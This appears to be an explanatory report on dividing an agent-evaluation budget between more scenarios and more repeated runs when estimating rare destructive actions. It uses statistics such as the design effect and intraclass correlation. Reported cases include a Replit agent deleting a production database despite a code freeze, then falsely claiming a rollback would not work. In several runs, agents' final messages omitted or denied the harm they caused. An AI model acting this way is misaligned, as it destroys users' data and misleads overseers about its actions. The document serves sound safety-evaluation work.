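# More scenarios or more repeated runs: dividing an evaluation budget when estimating rare harms by AI agents

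## The budget problem: scenarios, runs and rare harm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a command line, a web browser or a payment account, reads the result and chooses again. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly defines agents as systems that sense their surroundings and act on them with some autonomy to pursue a goal. Evaluators test agents by setting them tasks in simulated environments and counting how often something goes wrong. Each attempt and each new environment costs money, so evaluators with a fixed budget must choose between testing the agent once in each of many situations and testing it many times in fewer situations. The choice matters little for failures that occur at about the same low rate everywhere, but it matters a lot for destructive actions if they are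 rare and occur mostly in a few situations.

### Destructive actions and the Replit case

An action is destructive when it deletes, overwrites or otherwise damages something that the user wanted to keep and that the task gave the agent no reason to harm. Definitions vary in breadth. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for its GPT-5.6 models includes a narrow test of whether a model can finish a task without overwriting user changes and data that the testers placed in its way. The company's later safety overview for GPT-6 Astra is broader, listing unauthorized transactions, excessive access and the circumvention of controls alongside data loss. Among published real-world cases, data loss is the most common of these. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) counted 72 incidents in which an agent did real-world harm. Of these, 32 were data losses and 62 involved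 no attacker.

In one well-documented case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-company community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. By SaaStr's own account, after nine days of work the agent deleted the production database, the live one the app depended on, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* gives the date as 18 July. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the system, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent wrongly said that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand, as Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable.

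The hazard was an ordinary one. The preview and live versions of the app shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had never suspected, so an agent working on the preview could reach live records. Replit's documentation now describes two databases, with the agent's sessions connected to the development copy, so the same command in the same kind of session would today destroy test data instead.

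A case like this proves that the harm can happen, but it doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many comparable sessions ended well. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 agent-related events, including 92 safety failures with no adversary, of which 87 did real damage. They warn against estimating failure rates from the catalogue because it doesn't count the deployments in which nothing happened. Tests can be used to estimate a rate because they also count the runs that end without harm.

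### Why identical runs end differently

A scenario is one test situation, consisting of a task, an environment and the environment's starting state. A run is one complete attempt at the scenario by the agent, and the evaluator scores each run as harmful or not. Scoring should be based on what happened to the environment, because the agent's final message can omit or deny harm. Wang and colleagues therefore used code to inspect the files and database rows after each run. In 77 of 136 harmful runs by one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the final message omitted or denied the harm.

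Two runs of the same scenario can start identically and end in opposite ways. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each one at random from a probability distribution, and every token changes the distribution for the ones after it. A small difference in wording can lead to a different command, and the result of that command can change the rest of the run. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests are enough to make runs differ even when the evaluator sets the temperature, the parameter that controls the randomness of the draw, to zero.

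Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much repeated runs differ on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They ran twelve agent configurations ten times each over the whole set, for 60,000 runs, and found that pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair, at temperature zero, the model's reasoning about a bug was identical for 93 tokens and differed at the 94th. One run then went straight to a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. For one agent, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of tasks, but all five succeeded on only 15.5%, so the outcome varied between attempts on more than a third of the tasks.

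Those figures concern success at fixing bugs. The best evidence on harm comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran each of 15 scenarios based on real incidents at least 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Five scenarios never produced harm and four produced it every time. The other six ranged from 12 harmful runs in 30 (an agent that edited a wiki without approval) to 28 in 30. Chance clearly affects the outcome, but in most of these scenarios a few runs would have shown roughly what to expect.

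### Why scenarios differ

The same researchers built most of their scenarios in two versions, one with the hazard blamed in the incident report and a matched control without it. In the rebuilt Replit case, the project's automated tests use the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its own bug fix wipes the 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all 108 replications, five models did harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

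Changing the scenario affected the harm rate much more than changing the model did. Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variance, and differences between models for 2%. The model can still be decisive within a single scenario. For example, GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 60 runs of the Replit rebuild. A harm probability therefore applies only to a particular agent in a particular scenario, and estimating it for a new model requires new runs.

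All of these scenarios are based on incidents, so their hazards were already known. Ordinary work should contain far fewer hazards, and harm there should be rarer and more unevenly spread. The GPT-5.6 system card is consistent with this. On the test with planted data, the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, which leaves many failures, but when OpenAI simulated the model's use inside the company, misaligned behavior of every kind remained low in absolute terms. The Decoder reported that, after release, GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when they had given it full access with no sandbox (an isolated space that limits what a program can touch). The model tried to overwrite a variable holding a directory's location and instead erased the entire home directory. An evaluator who tested the model only inside a sandbox could have repeated those tests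 indefinitely without seeing this failure.

### Scenarios, runs and the average harm rate

Suppose an evaluator tests m scenarios with k runs in each, which makes mk runs in total. The scenario harm probability p_i is the chance that a single run of scenario i ends in harm. The average harm rate, μ, is the mean of these probabilities over all the scenarios the evaluator cares about, weighted by how often each occurs:

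μ = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + w_3p_3 + …

Here w_i is the share of the agent's use that falls in scenario i, and the shares add up to 1. If the evaluator draws scenarios at random in proportion to those shares, the number of harmful runs divided by mk is an unbiased estimate of μ for any m and k. The choice of m and k does affect how far a single estimate is likely to be from μ.

Published evaluations differ widely in how they divide runs among scenarios. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents in which about half of the elicited harms involve deleting or truncating data, each agent gets a single run in each of 150 instances (m = 150, k = 1). Wang and colleagues gave each model three runs per condition in their main tests and kept the 30 repetitions for their 15 chosen scenarios. Bjarnason and colleagues used m = 500 and k = 10, and they call single-run evaluation "methodologically unsound".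 Their argument is about comparing agents on a fixed list of tasks, where a lucky run can look like an improvement of two or three percentage points and only more runs can fix this. The argument is weaker when the scenarios are sampled from a much larger pool in which only a few are dangerous.

### A thousand runs, divided three ways

If 1% of the scenarios in a pool contain a hazard that triggers harm in half of runs, and the other 99% never lead to harm, the average harm rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.005, or 0.5%. An evaluator with 1,000 runs should expect five harmful ones however the runs are divided between scenarios and repeats, but the chance of seeing none depends on that division.

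Assume that the pool is very large, that the evaluator draws from it at random, and that runs of the same scenario are independent of each other. A scenario shows no harm in k runs either because it has no hazard (probability 0.99) or because it has one and all k runs happen to end well (probability 0.01 × 0.5^k). For m scenarios together:

P(no harm seen) = (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5^k)^m

- With 1,000 scenarios run once each, this is (0.99 + 0.005)^1000 = 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%.
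- With 100 scenarios run ten times each, 0.5^10 is about 0.001, which gives 0.99001^100, or about 37%.
- With 10 scenarios run a hundred times each, 0.5^100 is practically zero, which leaves 0.99^10, or about 90%.

With the same number of runs, the same agent would almost certainly reveal a problem under the first plan and would probably look safe under the third. Ten runs of a hazardous scenario miss the hazard only once in 1,024 times, so the remaining ninety runs in each scenario hardly improve the chance of detection. Nearly all the risk of seeing nothing comes from drawing ten scenarios that contain no hazard, and running those scenarios more times does not reduce that risk.

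The third plan also gives a poor estimate when it does find harm. In about 9% of such evaluations, exactly one of the ten scenarios is hazardous. That scenario produces around 50 harmful runs, so the evaluator reports a rate of about 5%, ten times the true rate. The estimates would average 0.5% over many repetitions of the whole evaluation, but almost no single evaluation would give a figure close to that.

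### The same rate, spread widely

Harm can also be diffuse. Suppose half of all scenarios can produce harm, but each does so in only 1% of runs. The average harm rate is again 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%, but the chance of seeing no harm in m scenarios with k runs each becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99^k)^m.

| Scenarios (m) | Runs in each (k) | No harm seen, concentrated case | No harm seen, diffuse case |
|---|---|---|---|
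| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 5 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% | 2.2% |

In the diffuse case, an evaluator could cut the number of scenarios from 1,000 to 100 and lose almost nothing. Even ten scenarios would leave only a 2.2% chance of a false all-clear, because about five of them could produce harm, and a hundred runs of each would give that harm a fair chance to appear. If scenarios are expensive to build, it makes sense to use fewer and repeat each one more often. In the concentrated case, cutting scenarios this way would make the evaluation unreliable.

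The top row of the table shows a problem with always setting k to 1. With one run per scenario, the two cases look the same, with about five harmful runs in five different scenarios. The evaluator learns the average rate of harm but not how it is distributed across scenarios, and cannot tell a scenario that fails every time from one that failed by bad luck. Finding out whether repeated runs are worthwhile therefore requires running some scenarios more than once.

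### The order of decisions

An evaluator first has to define the rate by deciding which outcomes count as harm, which scenarios belong to the pool, and how much weight each scenario should carry. The evaluator can then ask how concentrated harm is within that pool. A small pilot with at least two runs per scenario can give a first answer, which statisticians express as the intraclass correlation. They convert this into a design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the estimated rate.

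That answer, together with the costs of building and running a scenario, determines k, and the budget then determines m. Before the first run, the evaluator should also decide what to conclude if no harm appears, since observing no harm doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If single runs take hours, the planned number may exceed the budget, and the evaluator must decide what to shorten or give up. Finally, once the first results show which scenarios look dangerous, the evaluator must decide where to add follow-up runs and whether some probabilities are too low to measure by repetition alone.

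## Deciding which harm rate to estimate, and over which scenarios

The best way to divide runs among scenarios depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An operator planning to deploy an agent widely needs many scenarios to estimate how often the agent will do harm overall. A developer who has just repaired a known fault may need only one scenario to check whether that fault still occurs.

### Four quantities

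The average harm rate μ can be used to predict the number of harmful runs over a period of use. New scenarios usually improve the estimate of μ more than repeated runs do, because each new scenario is a fresh draw from the pool, while repeating a scenario adds information only about that scenario. The two are equally useful only if every scenario has the same harm probability.

The share of harm-capable scenarios is the fraction of the pool in which p_i exceeds some threshold. The evaluator has to state the threshold, since almost any scenario might produce harm once in a billion runs. At a threshold of 10%, the share is 1% in the concentrated pool of the previous section, where 1% of scenarios lead to harm half the time, and zero in the diffuse pool, where half of the scenarios lead to harm in 1% of runs. Yet both pools have an average harm rate of 0.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% raises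 the share in the diffuse pool to 50%.

Estimating this share takes many scenarios, because it is a fraction of the pool, and several runs of each to classify it as above or below the threshold. A scenario with a harm probability of 10% shows harm at least once in only 41% of five-run tests, but in 96% of thirty-run tests. A single harmful run doesn't prove that a scenario is above the threshold either, because a scenario with a harm probability of 1% will also show harm in about 5% of five-run tests.

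Estimating the probability of harm in one particular scenario requires repeated runs of that scenario. An evaluator checking whether an agent still wipes the database in the rebuilt Replit case learns nothing about this from running the agent on other tasks, unless a statistical model links them to that case. If the true probability is 50%, thirty runs give a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) of about nine percentage points, and halving that takes 120 runs.

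The last quantity is the difference between two agents' harm rates on the same scenarios. The evaluator runs both agents on each scenario and subtracts one result from the other, which removes the effect of whatever makes a scenario hard or dangerous for both. This can make the estimate much more precise. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training. On 104 banking-support tasks, its success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. The standard error of the difference was 1.2 points, compared with about 4.5 if each version had been tested on a separate random set of tasks.

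Once pairing has removed the shared difficulty, more of the remaining noise comes from chance differences between runs, so repeated runs help more here than they do for the average rate. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons of two models on data resembling human ratings of toxic and offensive posts. They found that, for a fixed total number of responses, using fewer items and as many as 100 responses per item could make a real difference between the models easier to detect. This held when they compared the average size of the models' errors, but when they counted the items on which one model beat the other, using more items worked better.

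Their simulation also made the weaker model worse across the whole data set. Destructive actions are less likely to follow that pattern. In most scenarios neither agent does harm, so their harm rates don't differ. Where harm does occur, the gap can be extreme, as it was between GPT-5.6-luna and other current models in the rebuilt Replit case. An evaluator who compares two agents on a handful of scenarios may therefore get a very precise measurement of a gap that disappears or reverses in other scenarios.

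### The AIR-BENCH experiment

The clearest published evidence that these quantities behave differently comes from chat models. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, assembled 5,694 risky requests to test whether models refuse them, covering 314 categories of risk taken from government regulations and company policies. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent each of these requests five times to two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. In a separate experiment, they collected 150 responses per request, or 854,100 per model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response was unsafe.

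| | Qwen, 5 responses | Qwen, 150 responses | Gemma, 5 responses | Gemma, 150 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |
| Share of all prompts | 13.5% | 27.3% | 1.5% | 5.1% |

Raising the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 150 barely changed the unsafe-response rate, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts to which Qwen had given five acceptable answers, 790 produced at least one unsafe answer in the 150-response run. That run used fresh responses and didn't reuse the first five, so it is an independent check on the earlier rate. Seven prompts that had failed in Qwen's first five responses didn't fail in the later 150, and the same happened with eight of Gemma's.

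The average failure rate can stay the same even as repeated runs reveal hundreds of new failing prompts. If 100 prompts each fail in 2% of responses, sampling five responses to each will produce about ten failures in 500 responses, spread across nearly ten different prompts. Each of those prompts will appear to fail at least 20% of the time, while the other ninety or so will appear safe although they aren't. These errors cancel in the average, which is still about 2%. With 150 responses to each prompt, about 95 of the 100 will have failed at least once, but the average will still be about 2%.

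The probability that at least one of k runs of scenario i is harmful is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, which rises with k, while the expected proportion of harmful runs stays at p_i. Broadwater and Broadwater found the same pattern on StrongREJECT, a smaller test with 313 harmful requests. Without a safety instruction, Qwen's unsafe-response rate was 5.9% at five responses per prompt and 6.2% at 25, while the number of failing prompts rose from 36 to 57.

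The count of failing prompts is also more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. When one of the researchers scored 200 responses by hand, the judge's verdicts matched on 80% of them, and about a fifth of the failures it reported were false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 200 and its errors are independent. A prompt that produces only safe responses will be flagged at least once in 2.5% of five-response tests, but in 53% of 150-response tests. As k grows, an evaluator who wants the share of harm-capable scenarios therefore needs a more reliable scoring method, or a rule that counts a scenario only if more than one run is harmful.

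These were single replies in a chat, whereas an agent's run may consist of dozens of actions and end in a changed file system. The particular counts are weak evidence of how many agent scenarios are dangerous, but the same arithmetic applies to agent runs.

### Whether shallow testing underestimates risk

Before this experiment, Broadwater (2026) concluded in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that shallow evaluation "systematically underestimates operational risk". The evidence included a calibration test on Gemma in which the estimated failure probability appeared to climb from near zero as samples per prompt increased, then level off.

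For the average rate, the claim is wrong, because with fixed prompts and settings the estimate is unbiased at any depth. A single shallow test can land above or below the true rate by chance, but it does not tend to fall below. The AIR-BENCH counts support this and are large enough to leave little doubt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), a longer paper on the same method, makes only the more cautious claim that shallow evaluation "may mischaracterize" the risk, and notes that the estimates averaged over prompts are already above zero at one sample.

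The claim is right about the number of failing prompts. For all four models tested in the longer paper, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower under repeated sampling than with three samples each. Any model that fails intermittently will produce this result, so it does not show that the failure rates estimated from three samples per prompt were too low.

The claim is also partly right if "operational risk" means the chance of at least one harmful outcome when the same situation keeps recurring, as it does for an agent that runs a job every night. After 100 repetitions, about 1% of the scenarios in the concentrated pool will have produced harm, compared with about 32% in the diffuse pool. The two pools have the same average harm rate, so an evaluator who cares about recurring jobs also needs repeated runs to tell them apart.

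Shallow tests can give a misleading rate if they use a different temperature setting from the deployed service, and more runs at the same setting would not correct the error. Broadwater found that Gemma's failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at temperature one, so a test at zero would understate the risk of a service that used the higher setting. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8, so a test at zero would overstate its risk at 0.8.

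Having too few scenarios is the more serious problem when harm is rare. As in the thousand-run example, evaluators with only ten scenarios will probably miss harm that occurs in only a small share of possible scenarios, however many times they repeat each one.

### A fixed suite or a sample from a wider population

Evaluators disagree about what a test suite result estimates. Some take it to estimate the harm rate over only the scenarios in the suite. Once they have run every scenario, differences between scenarios add no uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance variation between runs, which only repetition reduces. Others treat the suite as a sample of the situations an agent could meet. They have to allow for the situations the suite leaves out, so adding scenarios matters more than repeating runs.

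Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, takes the first view. Huang replayed public records of agent benchmarks to find how many tasks were enough to reach the same conclusion as the completed benchmark about which of two agents was better. On AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, 15% of the tasks were enough to meet all of Huang's targets, but on SWE-bench Verified it took 90%. Huang used the completed record as the standard throughout, and says that claims about future tasks "require a different model".

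One good reason for this restriction is that many decisions are about a fixed list, such as whether a new version of an agent still passes the tests that the old one passed. Another is that the people who build a suite usually choose its scenarios deliberately, so a formula that treats them as random draws describes a population that nobody has defined. Milletarì and Kundu use such a formula, but acknowledge that it assumes tasks are sampled independently, which the construction of a benchmark doesn't guarantee.

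The case for the wider view is that few people care about the test questions themselves. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that most evaluations are meant to reveal an underlying ability, so the uncertainty has to include what comes from the choice of questions. Test suites also change. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), the successor to the 2024 test, regenerates its prompts and adds risk categories as new regulations appear, so each release is only one of the prompt lists that the process could have produced.

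Milletarì and Kundu use a simulation to show how this choice affects the standard error. They simulated 20 tasks with widely varying success probabilities and ran each 20 times, for a mean success rate of 0.48. The standard error of that mean is about 0.020 as an estimate for those 20 tasks, but 0.073 as an estimate for the population the tasks came from. An analyst who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would report 0.025, which is wrong for both purposes.

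*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". The first is performance on the questions in the suite, and the second is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes a set of difficult science questions on which some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both findings can be correct, because one model may be better on those questions without enough evidence that it is better in general.

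A correction from survey statistics connects the two views. Suppose a suite has N scenarios and the evaluator tests m of them, chosen at random. If σ is the standard deviation of the harm probabilities across the suite, the choice of scenarios contributes a standard error of

σ × √[(N − m) / (m(N − 1))]

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) uses this factor to study how well a subset of a benchmark represents the whole. When N is much larger than m, the factor is close to 1/√m, the usual value for a sample from an unlimited population. When m equals N, it is zero.

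If ten of a suite's 1,000 scenarios contain a hazard that leads to harm half the time, and the others never lead to harm, the true average harm rate is 0.5% and σ is about 5 percentage points.

| Scenarios tested (m) | Standard error from choice of scenarios, suite of 1,000 as target | The same, unlimited population as target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 points | 0.50 points |
| 500 | 0.16 points | 0.22 points |
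| 1,000 | 0 | 0.16 points |

With 100 scenarios, the dispute hardly matters, because either way the error is about as large as the rate itself. It matters once the evaluator has tested most of the suite. Chance variation between runs remains even where the bottom row shows zero, and with one run of each of the 1,000 scenarios, it adds about 0.16 points of error. Four runs each would halve the total error for the fixed suite, from 0.16 to 0.08 points, but would reduce the error for the wider population only from 0.22 to 0.18.

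*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) expresses the total error as the gap between the tested items and the full list, plus the gap between the full list and the population it represents. Testing every item on the list removes the first gap but does not change the second.

For destructive actions in deployment, the wider view is usually right, because the harm an operator most needs to know about may occur in a situation that no test covers. The fixed-suite view suits a check on known failures. An evaluator can report both standard errors from the same data, as long as each is labeled with the scenarios it covers.

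### What counts as a separate scenario

All of this assumes that an evaluator can count scenarios, but a large suite may contain far fewer separate scenarios than prompts. Zeng and colleagues wrote five to ten base prompts for each risk category, with help from language models, and then had GPT-4o rewrite them, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority ("According to numerous cybersecurity experts..."). If every base prompt appears in three versions, their 5,694 prompts come from 1,898 originals.

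Such variants belong to one scenario family. They share a hazard or a template and tend to fail together, so an evaluator learns less about the wider population from a second variant than from a new hazard. For estimating the average harm rate, they are closer to repeated runs with some added variety. They are still useful for measuring the family's harm probability across different wordings, since a change of wording can turn a refusal into compliance. Zeng and colleagues chose their rewrites partly for that reason.

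In practice, two scenarios can be treated as one family if a single repair would remove the harm from both. Giving the agent its own development database protects the records in every version of the Replit case, whatever the company's name or number of customers. It would not stop an agent from erasing a home directory through a badly set variable, so that hazard belongs to another family.

Automatic generation makes this mistake easy to make on a large scale. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 templates and has a language model produce 50 versions of each. If hazards occur in 1% of templates and all versions of a template share its hazard, the chance that the suite contains no hazard is 0.99^20, or about 82%. With 1,000 separately conceived scenarios, the chance would be about 0.004%, even though a summary of results would show the same number of scenarios for both suites.

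Evaluators should therefore calculate a harm rate for each family and base the uncertainty on how much those rates vary between families. Broadwater and Broadwater partly did this. When they tested a method for ranking prompts for follow-up, they kept all prompts with the same intent together so that the method couldn't learn about one version from another. But they resampled prompts individually to compute their confidence intervals, and they warn that these intervals don't account for the dependence among prompts with the same intent.

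### Weighting by use in deployment

Even a suite with many separate families can give the wrong average if it includes them in the wrong proportions. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts at one task and 80% of attempts at another. With equal weights, the average is 50%. If users bring the harder task three times as often, the success rate they experience is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. More attempts at either task would make its estimated success rate more precise but would not correct the average.

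For rare harm, the discrepancy can be much larger, because safety suites contain hazards by design. Every AIR-BENCH prompt is risky, and each category has a similar number of base prompts, regardless of how often people make such requests. Broadwater converts failure rates on 90 of these prompts into expected incidents per 100,000 queries. For Gemma, the result is 5,361 if only harmful responses count, and 19,504 if failures to refuse count as well. Those figures would apply to a service that received only such requests. If one query in 1,000 were of this kind, the first figure would fall to about five per 100,000, plus any harm from the other queries.

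The harm from the rest can be the larger part. If h is the share of an agent's use that contains a hazard, the average harm rate is

μ = h × (harm rate with a hazard) + (1 − h) × (harm rate without one)

If the harm rate with a hazard is 25%, which is within the range Wang and colleagues found, and h is one session in 1,000, hazardous sessions contribute 0.025% to the average. If ordinary sessions end in harm only once in 1,000, they contribute 0.1%, four times as much. Knowing only that harm without a hazard stays below 1%, as it did in Wang and colleagues' controls, is therefore not enough to determine the average rate. An evaluator who wants that rate has to test many ordinary scenarios as well as the dangerous ones.

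The most direct way to get the weights is to take a random sample of recorded sessions, sort them into types and build scenarios in the same proportions. The evaluator can also include extra hazardous scenarios and reduce their weight afterwards, as long as their true frequency is known. However, the records don't cover uses that begin after the agent's release, and a sample of a few thousand sessions may contain no example of a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 sessions.

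When the frequency of a hazard is unknown, more runs will not reveal it. If h is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the contribution from hazardous sessions in the example above is between 0.0025% and 0.25%. It is then better to report the harm rate given the hazard, for example "harm in 25% of runs when the project's tests use the production database". An operator who knows how its own databases are set up can supply the frequency.

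## How concentrated harm reduces the value of repeated runs

As in the thousand-run example, repeated runs can't make up for too few scenarios when harm is concentrated. To calculate how much repeated runs help, an evaluator can split the error in the estimated rate into error from the choice of scenarios and error from chance variation in the agent's runs.

### The variance of the estimated rate

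A run scores 1 if it ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't. In a scenario with harm probability p_i, the score of a single run has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and the average score of k independent runs has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/k. Let σ_w² be the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) over all scenarios in the pool. It measures how much scores vary between runs of the same scenario (w stands for "within").

The probabilities p_i also differ from one scenario to another. Let σ_b² be their variance (b for "between"). An evaluator who draws a scenario at random and runs it k times gets a harm rate that varies for both reasons, with a variance of σ_b² + σ_w²/k. Averaging over m independently drawn scenarios divides this by m:

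Var(estimated rate) = σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula when they sample towns and then households within each town, and William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* derives it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied the decomposition to language models by treating a test's questions as draws from a much larger, unseen population.

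Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that if the total number of runs, mk, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so the only way to reduce the variance is to increase m. The best plan is then to run every available scenario once before repeating any, assuming that a new scenario uses no more of the budget than another run of an old one.

The formula also assumes that runs of the same scenario don't affect each other. This assumption fails if one run leaves behind files that the next one finds, so the evaluator should reset the environment before each run.

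### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

A single run of a randomly drawn scenario ends in harm with probability μ, so the total variance of its score, σ_b² + σ_w², equals μ(1 − μ). The intraclass correlation is the share of that total that comes from differences between scenarios:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

It is 0 if every scenario has the same harm probability, and 1 if each scenario either always or never leads to harm. Replacing σ_b² with ρμ(1 − μ) and σ_w² with (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ) in the variance formula gives

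Var(estimated rate) = [μ(1 − μ)/(mk)] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that mk independent runs would have. The second is the design effect, a survey-sampling term from the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would estimate the rate equally well. The difference between the total and the effective sample size matters for any formula that assumes independence. For example, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the number of "approximately independent" trials to calculate how strongly a harm-free test indicates safety, so repeated runs of the same scenario would count as fewer trials than the number of runs.

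In the concentrated pool from the first section, 1% of scenarios lead to harm in half of runs and the rest never do. The average of p_i² is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, and subtracting μ² = 0.000025 gives σ_b² = 0.002475. The total variance is 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975, so ρ is about 0.50. In the diffuse pool, where half of the scenarios lead to harm in 1% of runs, the same calculation gives a ρ of 0.005.

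| Division of 1,000 runs | Design effect, concentrated | Effective sample size, concentrated | Standard error, concentrated | Standard error, diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 1 | 1,000 | 0.22 points | 0.22 points |
| 100 scenarios, 10 runs each | 5.5 | 183 | 0.52 points | 0.23 points |
| 10 scenarios, 100 runs each | 50 | 20 | 1.58 points | 0.27 points |

In the concentrated pool, the third plan has a standard error of 1.58 percentage points, about three times the true rate of 0.5%, so it is useless for estimating that rate. In the diffuse pool, the same plan is almost as good as running a thousand separate scenarios.

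The effective sample size also roughly reproduces the earlier chances of seeing no harm. At a rate of 0.5%, 183 independent runs would show no harm about 40% of the time, and 20 runs about 90% of the time. The exact figures for the second and third plans were 37% and 90%.

The effective sample size can't exceed m/ρ, however large k is. At a ρ of 0.5, each scenario counts for at most two independent runs. A second run of the same scenario adds the equivalent of a third of an independent run, and going from ten runs to infinitely many adds less than a fifth.

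### The chance that harm recurs

For rare harm, ρ has a simple interpretation. Suppose an evaluator draws a scenario at random and runs it twice. The first run is harmful with probability E[p], the average of the p_i, and both runs are harmful with probability E[p²], the average of their squares. The chance that the second run is harmful, given that the first was, is therefore

r = E[p²] / E[p]

The intraclass correlation ρ is related to this recurrence probability r by ρ = (r − μ)/(1 − μ), so the two are almost the same when μ is very small. In the concentrated pool, r is 0.5 because every harmful run there comes from a scenario that leads to harm half the time. In the diffuse pool, r is 0.01.

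Adding harmless scenarios to a pool lowers E[p] and E[p²] by the same factor, so it changes ρ but not r. This makes r more suitable than ρ for applying results from a test suite full of hazards to ordinary use, where hazards are uncommon. r is also easy to check, because an evaluator who has seen one harmful run can run the same scenario again to see whether the harm recurs.

### Scenario families as a third level

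If scenarios come in families, the variance has three parts. Suppose the evaluator draws f families, builds s scenarios in each and runs every scenario k times. Let σ_f² be the variance between families and σ_s² the variance between scenarios of the same family. Then

Var(estimated rate) = σ_f²/f + σ_s²/(fs) + σ_w²/(fsk)

Only adding more families reduces the first term. The design effect becomes 1 + (k − 1)ρ + k(s − 1)ρ_f, where ρ is still the correlation between two runs of the same scenario and ρ_f is the correlation between runs of two different scenarios in one family.

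In the earlier suite of 20 templates with 50 versions each, ρ_f is also about 0.50 if hazards are as common as in the concentrated pool and all versions of a template share the same harm probability. With one run per version, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.50, or about 25, so the 1,000 runs give about as much precision as 39 independent runs. The standard error is 1.12 points, five times what an evaluator would calculate by counting the versions as separate scenarios.

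Families of related questions also increase the standard error in ordinary benchmarks. Miller examined MGSM, a set of 250 math problems that each appear in ten languages. Accounting for the shared problems made the standard error 1.9 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a problem. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

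An uncertainty estimate can account for one level of grouping in the data and miss another. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted everyday hazards, such as a misleading message from a friend, in tasks that agents carry out with simulated apps. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their 618 tasks, keeping all versions of a task together because a model's runs on one task aren't independent. But the 618 tasks come from 206 templates with three instances each, and the resampling treats those instances as unrelated. With all hazards present, the average pass rate was 31.3%, with a 95% interval of 29.5% to 33.1%. In the worst case, where the three instances of a template behave identically, the interval should be √3 times as wide, or about 28% to 34%. Resampling whole templates would have accounted for any similarity between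 instances.

### Repeated runs of rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues ran 15 incident replications at least 30 times each, which makes it possible to estimate how concentrated harm is. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses language-model agents to collect incident reports and rebuild the incidents as offline test environments. It produced 108 replications of 96 incidents. One company's model builds each replication, and another company's model reviews it. A scripted reckless agent must then cause harm in the version with the hazard but not in the control, which helps screen out replications where harm is impossible.

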